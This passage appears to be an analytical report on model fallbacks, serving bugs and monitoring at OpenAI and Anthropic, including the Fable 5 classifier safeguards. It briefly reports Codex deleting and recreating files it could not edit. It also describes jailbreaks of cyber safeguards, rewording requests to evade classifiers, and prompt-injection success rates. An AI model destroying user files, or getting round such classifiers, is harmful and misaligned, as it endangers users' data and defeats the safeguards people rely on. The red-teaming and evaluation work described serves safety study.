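Usage limits can also change which model responds. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying ChatGPT users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking, although they couldn't select the mini model themselves. Codex later gained a "Luna Reserve" for people who reached their five-hour limit. Users can tell from the name that the model has changed, but not everything that changes with it. In *New “Luna Reserve” in Codex after hitting the 5-hour limit*, a user reported that Luna couldn't inspect a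 browser tab, which the task had been doing until then. OpenAI's support staff said this was probably because Luna lacked the tool. OpenAI has dropped at least one such fallback. Since September, Plus and Pro subscribers who reach their voice limit no longer switch to a mini voice model.

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the original GPT-6 models, has a safeguard that doesn't need a second model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained Astra so that it can make the model more cautious for users flagged as potentially high-risk. Astra then refuses a wider range of requests that could serve both good and bad purposes. Because flagged users still get Astra, they don't see a sudden drop in ability, and the safety evaluation at least covers the weights they are using. The change is harder to detect from outside than the Codex switch was, because Astra would correctly appear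 in the log for both flagged and unflagged users. Astra's refusal rate for ordinary users wouldn't apply to flagged users.

Approved security professionals can instead have safeguards relaxed. OpenAI now calls its verification scheme Daybreak. It has a basic tier, Blue, and a stricter one, Red. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but relaxing Astra's standard safeguards requires Red. With GPT-6.1 Terra, even a customer with Red access must request Daybreak in each API call, or the standard safeguards apply. On the older Chat Completions endpoint, they always apply. OpenAI warns that an ordinary response from Terra doesn't confirm that Daybreak is on. An approved tester could therefore send identical prompts to "GPT-6.1 Terra" through two endpoints and measure different refusal rates. To make either result reproducible, the tester would have to record the endpoint, approval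 tier and Daybreak setting as well as the model's name.

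## Anthropic's three serving errors of August and September 2025

In August and early September 2025, Anthropic accidentally made the replies of several Claude models worse, and it took weeks to find the causes. OpenAI's rerouting, by contrast, was deliberate, even when it didn't tell users. In a postmortem (an engineering account of a failure) published on 17 September, Anthropic attributed the problem to three separate faults in the serving stack. The table combines details from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* and Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

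| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short requests went to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | Servers set up for very long prompts |
| A misconfiguration corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August | TPU servers of the Claude API |
| The same misconfiguration | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | TPU servers of the Claude API |
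| A compiler bug disturbed the choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5, some Sonnet 4 requests, later also Opus 3 | 26 August to 5 September (no dates given for Opus 3) | TPUs |

TPUs are Google's AI chips. Anthropic also runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

### Short requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic had set up some of its Sonnet 4 servers for very long prompts. From 5 August, it mistakenly sent short prompts to these servers in 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a change in load balancing, which spreads requests over the available machines, made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

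InfoQ's report doesn't explain why these servers gave worse replies to short prompts. One possible reason is that some methods of extending a model's context window change how it represents each word's position, which can slightly reduce accuracy on short texts. A log of which model served each request would not have revealed the problem, because both groups of servers ran Sonnet 4.

The average of 0.8% hides how unevenly the harm fell. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a user's request, later requests tended to go to the same server. A common reason for doing this is the prompt cache, since a conversation can reuse its stored states only where they are stored. Suppose 1,000 people send 50 requests each, and 0.8% of these 50,000 requests, or 400, go to the wrong servers. If the stack chose a server afresh each time, the chance that a given person got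 at least one bad reply would be

1 − 0.992^50 ≈ 33%

so about 330 people would share the 400 bad replies, and most of them would shrug off the one they got. With perfectly sticky routing, eight people would get 50 bad replies each and the other 992 would get none. The eight would be right to say that Claude had become much worse, and everyone else would be right to say that it hadn't. Trying again wouldn't help the eight either.

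*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites the episode as a case where bugs went undetected for weeks "despite affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at peak". That makes the monitoring sound slightly worse than it was, because the share peaked less than a week before the fix and had been far smaller for more than three weeks before the load-balancing change.

### Wrong tokens from the TPU servers

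On 25 August Anthropic put a faulty configuration on the TPU servers behind its API. It caused errors while the model was generating tokens, so replies could contain stray characters or words. A reader can skip over a stray character in ordinary prose, but one wrong token can make a program or a structured tool call fail.

Anthropic noticed this fault first in its strongest models. In a notice copied in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), it told users of Opus 4.1 that they might have seen "lower intelligence, malformed responses" or trouble with tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It attributed the fault to a new version of the inference stack, which it had already withdrawn for Opus 4.1. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, puts the duration at 56.5 hours. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on 30 August, but by the postmortem's dates Sonnet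 4 kept producing corrupted output until 2 September, so finding the fault in one model evidently didn't lead the company straight to the others on the same servers.

The compiler bug affected a later step. For each token, a model gives a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and the server usually draws from a shortlist of the k most likely ones (*top-k*). Sorting a large vocabulary exactly is slow, so Anthropic used a faster approximate method that should nearly always find the right candidates. A change in Anthropic's code triggered a dormant bug in XLA, the compiler that translates such operations into TPU instructions, and the approximate search could then return the wrong shortlist.

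A wrong shortlist can do a lot of damage, because the server rescales whatever is on it:

P'(i) = P(i) / (sum of P over the shortlist)

Suppose a model completing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, "a" 5%, "located" 3% and "Lyon" 2%. If the search loses "Paris", the other three rise to 50%, 30% and 20%. The model computed the right answer, but the server can no longer output it. This differs from ordinary numerical variation, which can change which of two nearly equal tokens is chosen.

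### Why it took weeks

Anthropic opened a public incident in the first week of September, a month after the first fault began. It credited "detailed community reports" with helping it find the causes. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its own evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model that writes a wrong word and then corrects it still gets full marks on a benchmark that checks only the final answer.

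The misrouting was also hard to detect with tests because it would have lowered average scores only slightly. Suppose Sonnet 4 solved 80% of some set of tasks on an ordinary server and only 60% on a long-context one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score would fall by 0.16 percentage points. Even in the worst hour, it would fall by only 3.2 points. Sticky routing makes detection harder still, because all the requests in a test might go to one server, which would almost certainly be an ordinary one.

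The faults also overlapped. Between 26 August and 2 September, Sonnet 4 seems to have been exposed to all three, while Opus 4.1 had one and Haiku 3.5 had another. Anthropic said that each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which left "a confusing mix of reports". No single cause would have explained all the complaints.

The most direct evidence was in users' conversations, but Anthropic's privacy rules limited when its engineers could read them, particularly if users hadn't submitted them as feedback. The people who could have recognised a corrupted reply therefore mostly weren't allowed to read it. These rules are worth having even though they made the errors harder to diagnose. The obvious way to reduce the problem is to make it easier for users to submit bad conversations themselves.

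Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality tests in more places, including on production systems, and better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, thought the plan relied too heavily on evaluations. He noted that the company's published test for the compiler bug only printed its output, whereas a proper unit test would check it automatically. He is right that unit testing could help with the compiler bug, since a small test of the shortlist could catch it without any language model, but no unit test of the sampling code would have caught the misrouted requests.

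### Silent faults in open-source engines

Other serving software has similar faults. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study of 929 bugs in five inference engines, in which over 35% caused symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong output or a program that hung. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 resolved cases from vLLM and SGLang in which output had got worse without any error message. About 31% were caused by the engine's general logic, 26% by the code or settings for a particular model, 25% by the low-level programs that run on the chip, and 19% by numerical precision alone.

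In one of these cases, Google's Gemma 3 model lost nearly 30% of its accuracy on a common benchmark when it ran on the vLLM engine. When asked to add up a food order, it correctly priced the items at $15, $3 and $2, but then added 15 + 15 + 15. Developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations before they found an error in how the engine limited which earlier tokens the model could use.

EKKA looks for such errors by running the same prompt through the suspect engine and a slower, trusted program, and comparing the intermediate numbers at each stage. Small differences are normal, so it divides them by the error that rounding causes in the trusted program:

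R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

X_T is the suspect engine's result, X_R is the trusted program's result at the same low precision, and Y_R is the trusted program's result at full precision. The bars measure the size of a difference, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If rounding alone puts the trusted program off by 0.02 and the suspect engine is off by 0.03, R is 1.5, which is unremarkable. If the engine is off by 2, R is 100. EKKA looks for the earliest stage at which R rises and stays high. On the researchers' benchmark, it identified the right component on the first attempt in 80% of cases, at a cost of about $30 per case. It also found four errors the developers hadn't known about.

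Customers of a closed model can't use the method. It covers only the model's own computations, so it would suit a problem like a faulty kernel much better than a request sent to the wrong server.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI faced similar complaints that autumn, after launching its GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September. Its investigation found no single large fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week in which a group of engineers did nothing but propose and test possible causes.

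OpenAI first narrowed the problem by moving all its employees onto the setup that customers used and removing over 60 feature flags, which turn a piece of code on for some users and off for others. It also upgraded Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. This avoids much of the privacy problem, since the user chooses to send the conversation.

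The engineers then ran evaluations on each type of hardware separately. Some older machines performed slightly worse, and a statistical model of Codex user retention gave this finding some support, so OpenAI took those machines out of service. A bug in *constrained sampling*, which forces a model's output into a required format, had pushed the model into token sequences unlike those in its training. As a result, some answers changed language mid-sentence, in one example from English to Korean. OpenAI estimates that the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Claude users had seen stray characters for different reasons, so the symptom alone doesn't identify the fault.

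Some complaints came from how people used Codex. When a conversation grows too long, Codex asks the model to summarise it and continues from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that the model's performance falls with each summary in a session, and more sessions were using summaries. The engineers also found that OpenAI had started sending two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools, but this made no difference.

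The account is persuasive partly because it includes causes that the engineers ruled out. It ends with OpenAI setting up a permanent team for Codex's performance in real use. That kind of attention seems to have made OpenAI's response faster in May 2026, but not more open. According to AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, OpenAI acknowledged reports that GPT-5.5 had got worse in Codex and announced the next day that it had fixed two issues from the previous 48 hours or so. It never published what the issues were.

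### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The next long episode of quality problems affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, all made in the software around the model.

The first was deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, because long periods of thinking could make the program look frozen. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change inside Claude Code and let users switch back, but most kept the new default. After complaints, it restored high effort on 7 April and called the decision "the wrong tradeoff". In the same account, Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true only if a model's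 default settings don't count as part of the model, a distinction that matters little to a user who gets a worse answer.

The second change, on 26 March, was a buggy caching optimisation. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to repair a payment system. Claude works out that it mustn't rename a certain function because another program relies on it, and makes some edits. The developer then goes away for 90 minutes. By then the prompt cache has dropped the conversation, so the next request has to process everything again at full price. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), gave the extreme case of a 900,000-token conversation, where this would use up a significant part of a customer's allowance.

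To shorten the conversation at that point, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once after an hour of inactivity, keep the latest block, and then go back to sending the full history. Because of a bug, every later request in the session also carried the instruction to keep only the latest block. If the developer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step disappeared. The history still contained Claude's edits but not its reasons for them, so Claude might rename the function after all. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

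The bug probably also raised the costs that the change was meant to lower. When Claude Code deleted reasoning from the middle of a conversation, the text after it no longer matched the prompt cache. Anthropic believes the resulting cache misses explain why some customers reached their usage limits unusually fast.

The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests include. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause and fixed it on 10 April. Afterwards it asked Claude models to review the code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code,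 but Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change was an addition to the system prompt on 16 April, the day Opus 4.7 came out. It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal tests had shown no loss. Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the limits on 20 April. (A Reddit user told a different story, that the instructions were still in the prompt after that date.)

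Stella Laurenzo had meanwhile analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that she found Claude reading less before editing and reasoning less deeply. This fits Anthropic's account, but it doesn't establish how much each change contributed. Some users suggested a cause that the account leaves out. They said that Claude Code hands parts of a job to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expect, and that users can see this only in the detailed logs. If so, Haiku may have produced some of the work that seemed to show Opus getting worse.

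Anthropic's account came about seven weeks after the first change, a delay that an outside engineer pointed out to LeadDev. The company said it could immediately confirm that its API and inference layer were unaffected, which it could not have done in August 2025. The production tests it had promised may be the reason. If so, the tests worked but missed the problem because this time it was in a part of the stack they didn't cover. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and introduce risky changes gradually.

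### Testing the live service

Outsiders have also started to test these services continuously. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the company Marginlab responded to the September 2025 postmortem by running Claude Code every day on a set of programming tasks. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the smallest change in success rate that would be statistically significant.

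| Tasks | Smallest significant change |
| --- | --- |
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 points |
| 350 (one week) | 4.8 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points |

The word limits of April 2026 were in place for four days, or about 200 tasks. With that many tasks, only a change of roughly six points would have counted, so a drop of three points would have gone unnoticed. An automated test would also have missed the caching bug, because such tests don't usually pause for an hour.

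Running more tasks is an impractical way to detect rare faults, because the number needed grows with the square of the precision. Detecting the 0.16-point drop in the invented Sonnet 4 example would take around 290,000 tasks. If the operator tested the long-context servers separately, the drop there would be 20 points, and 50 tasks could be enough to detect it. This is the best argument for OpenAI's approach of running evaluations on each type of hardware. Only the operator can test servers separately, because customers can't choose their server.

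Customers can check cheaply whether an endpoint has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints for over four months, using the probabilities of a single token. These checks cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which might have been expected to be the most stable. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details. Such a check doesn't show whether a change is an improvement or a fault, and a fault in 0.8% of requests would affect only about six of the 720 hourly checks in a month.

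### Effects on safety

In their accounts, Anthropic and OpenAI report measurements only of how many requests or sessions a fault affected, or how well the model did its work. They don't report whether the models refused fewer harmful requests, or more harmless ones. We can't infer this from the loss of quality, because refusals can collapse while quality holds steady, as Kadadekar found with quantized models, and the reverse may also be possible.

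Serving errors could plausibly cause harm. A faulty shortlist could drop the token that would have begun a refusal, and Kaya's experiment with compliant openings suggests that the first few tokens matter. It could equally spoil a dangerous answer. The risk is more concrete with coding agents. The caching bug left the user's instructions in place, so Claude could still read an explicit order not to touch a database, but it could lose its own earlier conclusion that something was dangerous. OpenAI's engineers found reports of Codex deleting and recreating a file when it couldn't edit it, which can lose the file if something interrupts the agent between the two steps. They attributed this to the model's behaviour, not to a serving fault.

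An operator that already runs quality tests on its live servers could add a set of harmful and harmless requests at little extra cost, and should report the results separately for each group of servers. Suppose a fault raises the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 5% on servers that handle 0.8% of traffic. The rate for the whole service would rise from 1% to 1.03%, too little to notice. A thousand test requests sent directly to the faulty servers would produce about 50 harmful replies, compared with the 10 expected without the fault.

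## Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model: what Anthropic deployed and tested

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is designed to pass some user requests to an older model. OpenAI had done the same in Codex four months earlier, at first without telling users. Anthropic described most of its handovers at launch and published tests of the model with and without them, so outsiders can compare what it tested with what users receive. The exception, a safeguard against AI development by competitors, at first operated without users' knowledge.

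### One model under two names

In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, from the public, partly because it was so good at getting past computer security, according to Fortune (2026). In June, Anthropic released a successor under two names. Claude Mythos 5 was released to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software, and Claude Fable 5 was released to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, mainly safety classifiers that stop it from answering certain requests.

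The classifiers that Anthropic announced at launch cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, the large-scale collection of a model's replies to train a competing model. When one fires, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead of Fable 5. For the cyber safeguard, a *probe*, a detector that uses the model's internal activations, screens all traffic, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags.

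Anthropic made the classifiers broad so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. It had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. But Mythos 5 had beaten specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell. This skill helps people develop gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable 5 therefore passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

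Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. They triggered far more often in its own tests, which used other kinds of requests.

| Requests | How often the safeguards triggered |
| --- | --- |
| Early use by customers | Under 5% of sessions |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (practical coding tasks) | 20.9% of attempts |
| Anthropic's misuse audit | Over half of conversation transcripts |
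| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser component) | 407 of 410 attempts |

The classifiers are meant to produce a spread like this, so the 5% figure is a poor guide to how safe the service is.

### What users saw after a block

The handover worked differently depending on how the request arrived. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, there were three arrangements.

| Interface | What happened to a flagged request | What the user or developer could see |
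| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's website, desktop and mobile apps | Opus 4.8 answered automatically | A notice naming the model |
| Messages API | Fable 5's reply was blocked, unless the developer had opted in to a fallback | The reason for the block, or the name of the fallback model |
| Some other Claude interfaces | Opus 4.8 answered automatically, and this couldn't be changed | An event in the session's record |

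Anthropic justifies the fallback by arguing that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than an outright refusal. But the same question to "Fable 5" could get a full answer in the app and no answer through the API. An outside researcher who tested only the API with its default settings would see many refusals and none of the Opus 4.8 answers that most people in the apps received.

The researcher would also have to separate classifier blocks from the model's own refusals. According to Anthropic's billing guide, both are labeled "refusal", and a separate category field shows which classifier caused a block.

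### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic promised in its launch post to discuss each of Fable 5's new safeguards, but covered only the three areas above. The 319-page system card described a fourth. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage, which the writer Jonathon Ready had pointed out. When users asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips, Anthropic would make Fable 5's help less effective without telling them or switching them to another model.

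Anthropic said it could change the prompt, add *steering vectors* (numbers that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction), or use *parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (training a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour). It estimated that these changes would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

A log would still have correctly listed Fable 5 as the model. But a researcher measuring its skill at this kind of work would have been testing the weakened version, with no way to know it.

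The technical restriction was meant to avoid speeding up other companies that might build equally dangerous systems without similar protections. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the company argued that a technical restriction would be effective against those most willing to break the ban.

Researchers and policy experts, some of whom usually side with Anthropic, began criticizing the policy within hours, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's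 work on an AI scientist, worried about its effect on medical research that depends on AI.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that if the company with the best model wants to slow down the most advanced AI, it should stop using that model for AI research and let everyone else use it. He said Anthropic had done the opposite, so it would keep advancing and its lead would grow.

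Anthropic ended the secrecy on 10 June, the day after launch. It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and that the API would return a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, which let the company release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. A spokesperson also warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

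A visible notice does make a classifier easier to probe. If the notice appears every time the classifier fires, anyone can reword a request until it goes away, so the operator has to block a wider range of wordings. But a false positive harms the user much more when it is hidden. A researcher wrongly flagged under a visible fallback gets a decent answer from Opus 4.8 and knows to be careful with it, but under the hidden safeguard might build on a deliberately weakened answer for weeks. Users also couldn't have reported the mistake, so Anthropic would have lost its main evidence of how many false positives there were. A well-funded rival laboratory could notice the drop by comparing Fable 5's work with another model's, but a student probably couldn't.

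The visible fallback addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's objection. Willison, too, would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction completely. The restriction still applies to Anthropic's current Fable models.

### How the system card changed

Anthropic revised the card on 11 June and listed the changes at the front. It changed the description of the safeguard to say that flagged requests go to an Opus model. It also removed a footnote about the alignment of models running the hidden version, and the word "further" from a passage on risk, to make clear that this safeguard was now the same kind as the others.

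That passage concerns the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at another AI company. Anthropic counts the restriction as reducing this risk, because it gives rivals less reason to use Fable 5 for important work. The card also presents the restriction as a way to slow competitors down.

A section on *model welfare* (the possibility that a model has interests that matter) still describes the original version. Early prototypes repeatedly made Mythos 5's reasoning fail and led to what Anthropic calls apparent distress, but the version Anthropic launched did not. Mythos 5 preferred the visible fallback but expressed some concerns.

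Anthropic disclosed in the changelog what it had replaced, but the card's cover is still dated 9 June, before the safeguard the card now describes existed. Anthropic also removed the estimate of 0.03% of traffic from the description and didn't add a figure for the visible version. The changelog lists no new safety tests for the changed system. To learn what Fable 5 did with these requests on its first day, readers have to read the changelog and then find a copy of the old text, such as Willison's.

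### Which model each test used

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but only Fable 5 has safeguards, so Anthropic had to choose which one to use for each test. It usually explains its choice.

| Subject of the tests | What Anthropic tested | Reason for the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber capabilities | Mythos 5, safeguards off | To measure the underlying risk, and what trusted partners can use |
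| Resistance to cyber jailbreaks | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | To test the safeguards themselves |
| Harmful and sensitive requests | Both | Mythos 5 gives the more conservative picture, and Fable 5 is what users meet |
| Misuse of agents, and hidden instructions | Mythos 5 | To keep blocks and fallbacks out of the model's own score |
| Alignment | Mythos 5, plus a small audit of Fable 5 | To focus on the model, with a partial check of the deployed system |

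Without a system prompt, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of general harmful requests and Mythos 5 to 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. These requests cover 16 policy areas, most of them presumably outside the new classifiers' range. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's website had a larger effect, raising Fable 5's rate to 98.51%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests that Fable 5 refused from 0.01% to 0.49%.

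In tests of AI agents in Claude Code, Mythos 5 without the safeguards refused 90.25% of malicious requests, compared with 95.24% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic argues that testing Fable 5 would mix up the model's behaviour with that of the classifiers. That is a good reason to publish the figure for Mythos 5, but most people use Fable 5 with the classifiers, and Anthropic gives no figure for that. It may well be better than 90.25%, since the classifiers should catch many of these requests.

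The fallback could increase the risk of *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page. The table gives the share of attempted attacks that succeeded in Anthropic's tests, with both models using extended reasoning.

| Setting | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 0.45% | 7.03% |
| Coding, with extra safeguards | 0.41% | 2.09% |
| Using a computer's screen | 0.82% | 7.14% |
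| Using a computer's screen, with extra safeguards | 0.46% | 5.11% |

Anthropic writes that Fable 5 inherits Mythos 5's resistance and that the fallback adds another layer of protection. The inherited resistance applies only while Fable 5 is doing the work. If a classifier switches a coding job to Opus 4.8 halfway through, Opus 4.8 reads the remaining files, and by these measures it is between 5 and 16 times as easy to mislead. The fallback adds protection when a user asks for something dangerous, but it makes an innocent user's agent easier to mislead when the agent meets a hostile web page. Anthropic didn't publish a test of jobs that switch midway.

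Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk describes Fable 5's behaviour as "a mixture" of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's, but discusses only Mythos 5 because Opus 4.8 has its own system card. As with GPT-5's router, separate results for each model don't show how the mixture behaves.

### The cyber tests

Anthropic does not publish separate cyber capability scores for Fable 5, reasoning that the classifiers fire so consistently on these tests that Fable 5 would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, which counts how many of 16 milestones a model reaches in attacking a browser component, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56.

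The classifiers flagged 407 of the 410 ExploitBench attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so Fable 5 had usually done some of the work before Opus 4.8 could have taken over. Anthropic partly addresses this concern with cyber tests in which a block ended the task instead of starting a handover. Fable 5 made no progress in those tests, but its early work might still help Opus 4.8 get further than it could alone. Running the tests with the fallback on would show whether it does, and since Anthropic already had the test set up, it's a little surprising that it relied on an inference.

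Those results involve no attempt to evade the safeguards. To test evasion, Anthropic used an automated red-teamer, a model that tried to get short, mostly simple cyber tasks done and could rewind or start again when blocked. Fable 5 completed 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. The 5% measures how often someone could get at Fable 5's own abilities. That is the right measure if the aim is to keep those abilities away from attackers, who could use Opus 4.8 directly anyway. It can't be the completion rate for the whole service in an app, where blocked requests go to Opus 4.8.

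Outside testers had mixed results. In a private contest, 2,000 submissions produced no successful jailbreak. A public contest, run on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, received about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task. Contestants had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours, and about two days later found one that sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's task. By release, it had not reliably jailbroken long tasks from start to finish. Anthropic accepts that no such safeguard is perfect and aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. To help catch them, it keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days.

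### Testing Fable 5 with its safeguards on

The closest test to what users meet is a short part of the alignment assessment. In the main assessment, a version of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 itself interviewed and provoked Mythos 5 in about 2,900 investigations, each usually containing many conversations, and Mythos Preview scored the results. It then ran a smaller version with the safeguards on, as follows:

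1. Anthropic placed Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 behind the classifiers it was using in early June, and left Fable 5's fallback switched on.
2. It chose only the instructions meant to provoke misuse, such as help with fraud or weapons.
3. A version of Opus 4.8 that had been trained to be helpful without refusing played the user, with a limit of 50 actions per investigation.
4. It ran about 440 investigations per model and scored each one for signs of misuse, with low scores being better.

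Overall, Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 or the other recent models. Requests to Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in over half of the conversation transcripts.

Fable 5 with its fallback beat Opus 4.8 alone, even though Mythos 5 had done about as well as Opus 4.8 on misuse in the main assessment and Opus 4.8 took part in more than half of Fable 5's conversations. One likely reason is that a harmful request to Fable 5 has to get past more checks. Another is that the classifiers choose which model answers based on the request, and such a mixture can do better than either model alone, as Bhatti and Vaddina showed for routers. Anthropic didn't test these explanations separately.

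The figure of "over half of transcripts" may also reflect a low fallback rate per turn. If a classifier flagged 4% of turns at random, for example, a 20-turn conversation would avoid a flag with a probability of 0.96^20, or 44%, so 56% of such conversations would include a fallback. Anthropic sensibly reports the classifiers' block rate per turn, per branch of a conversation and per investigation. The launch figure of under 5% counts sessions, so it can't be compared directly with a rate for single requests.

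This was a true safeguards-on evaluation and a useful one, but Anthropic calls it lightweight. It covered attempted misuse but not honesty, reckless actions by agents, or harmless requests that the classifiers block by mistake.

The coding results give some idea of what a handover costs an ordinary user. On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with Opus 4.8 finishing 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts. If those attempts had been typical, one would expect

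0.791 × 88.0% + 0.209 × 82.7% = 86.9%

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. The classifiers may have flagged harder tasks than average, or a model may do worse when it takes over another model's half-finished work. With 445 attempts per model, chance could also account for much of the gap. On SWE-bench Pro, another coding test, the safeguards lowered the score only slightly, from 80.3% for Mythos 5 to 80% for Fable 5.

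### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

These figures describe the classifiers Anthropic used in early June, which it soon changed. It suspended access to both models on 12 June. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, the suspension followed a US export-control directive. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it added a classifier that it admitted flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

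Anthropic has kept the basic design through Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The fallback model now depends on the subject of the flagged request, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Opus 5 takes requests about biology, chemistry and frontier AI development, while the older Opus 4.8 still takes those about offensive cybersecurity, presumably because Anthropic wants a less capable model there. If someone tries to extract Fable's private reasoning, no model answers.

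In the apps, a notice explains the switch and a label shows which model replied. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back, even if later messages aren't flagged. The classifiers also check files, search results and saved memories, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. If users turn automatic switching off, a flagged conversation pauses and they decide what to do.

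A fallback is still optional on the API. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* covers Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as well as Fable 5, so classifiers that can decline a request are no longer limited to the strongest models. Developers originally had to name the fallback model in their request, but they can now ask for the default, and Anthropic picks a model for each category of refusal. The response includes the name of the model that answered.

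Several details could still mislead a tester:

- If a classifier stops a reply that is already streaming to the user, the fallback model continues from the text so far, so two models write one answer. Without streaming, the fallback model starts again from nothing.
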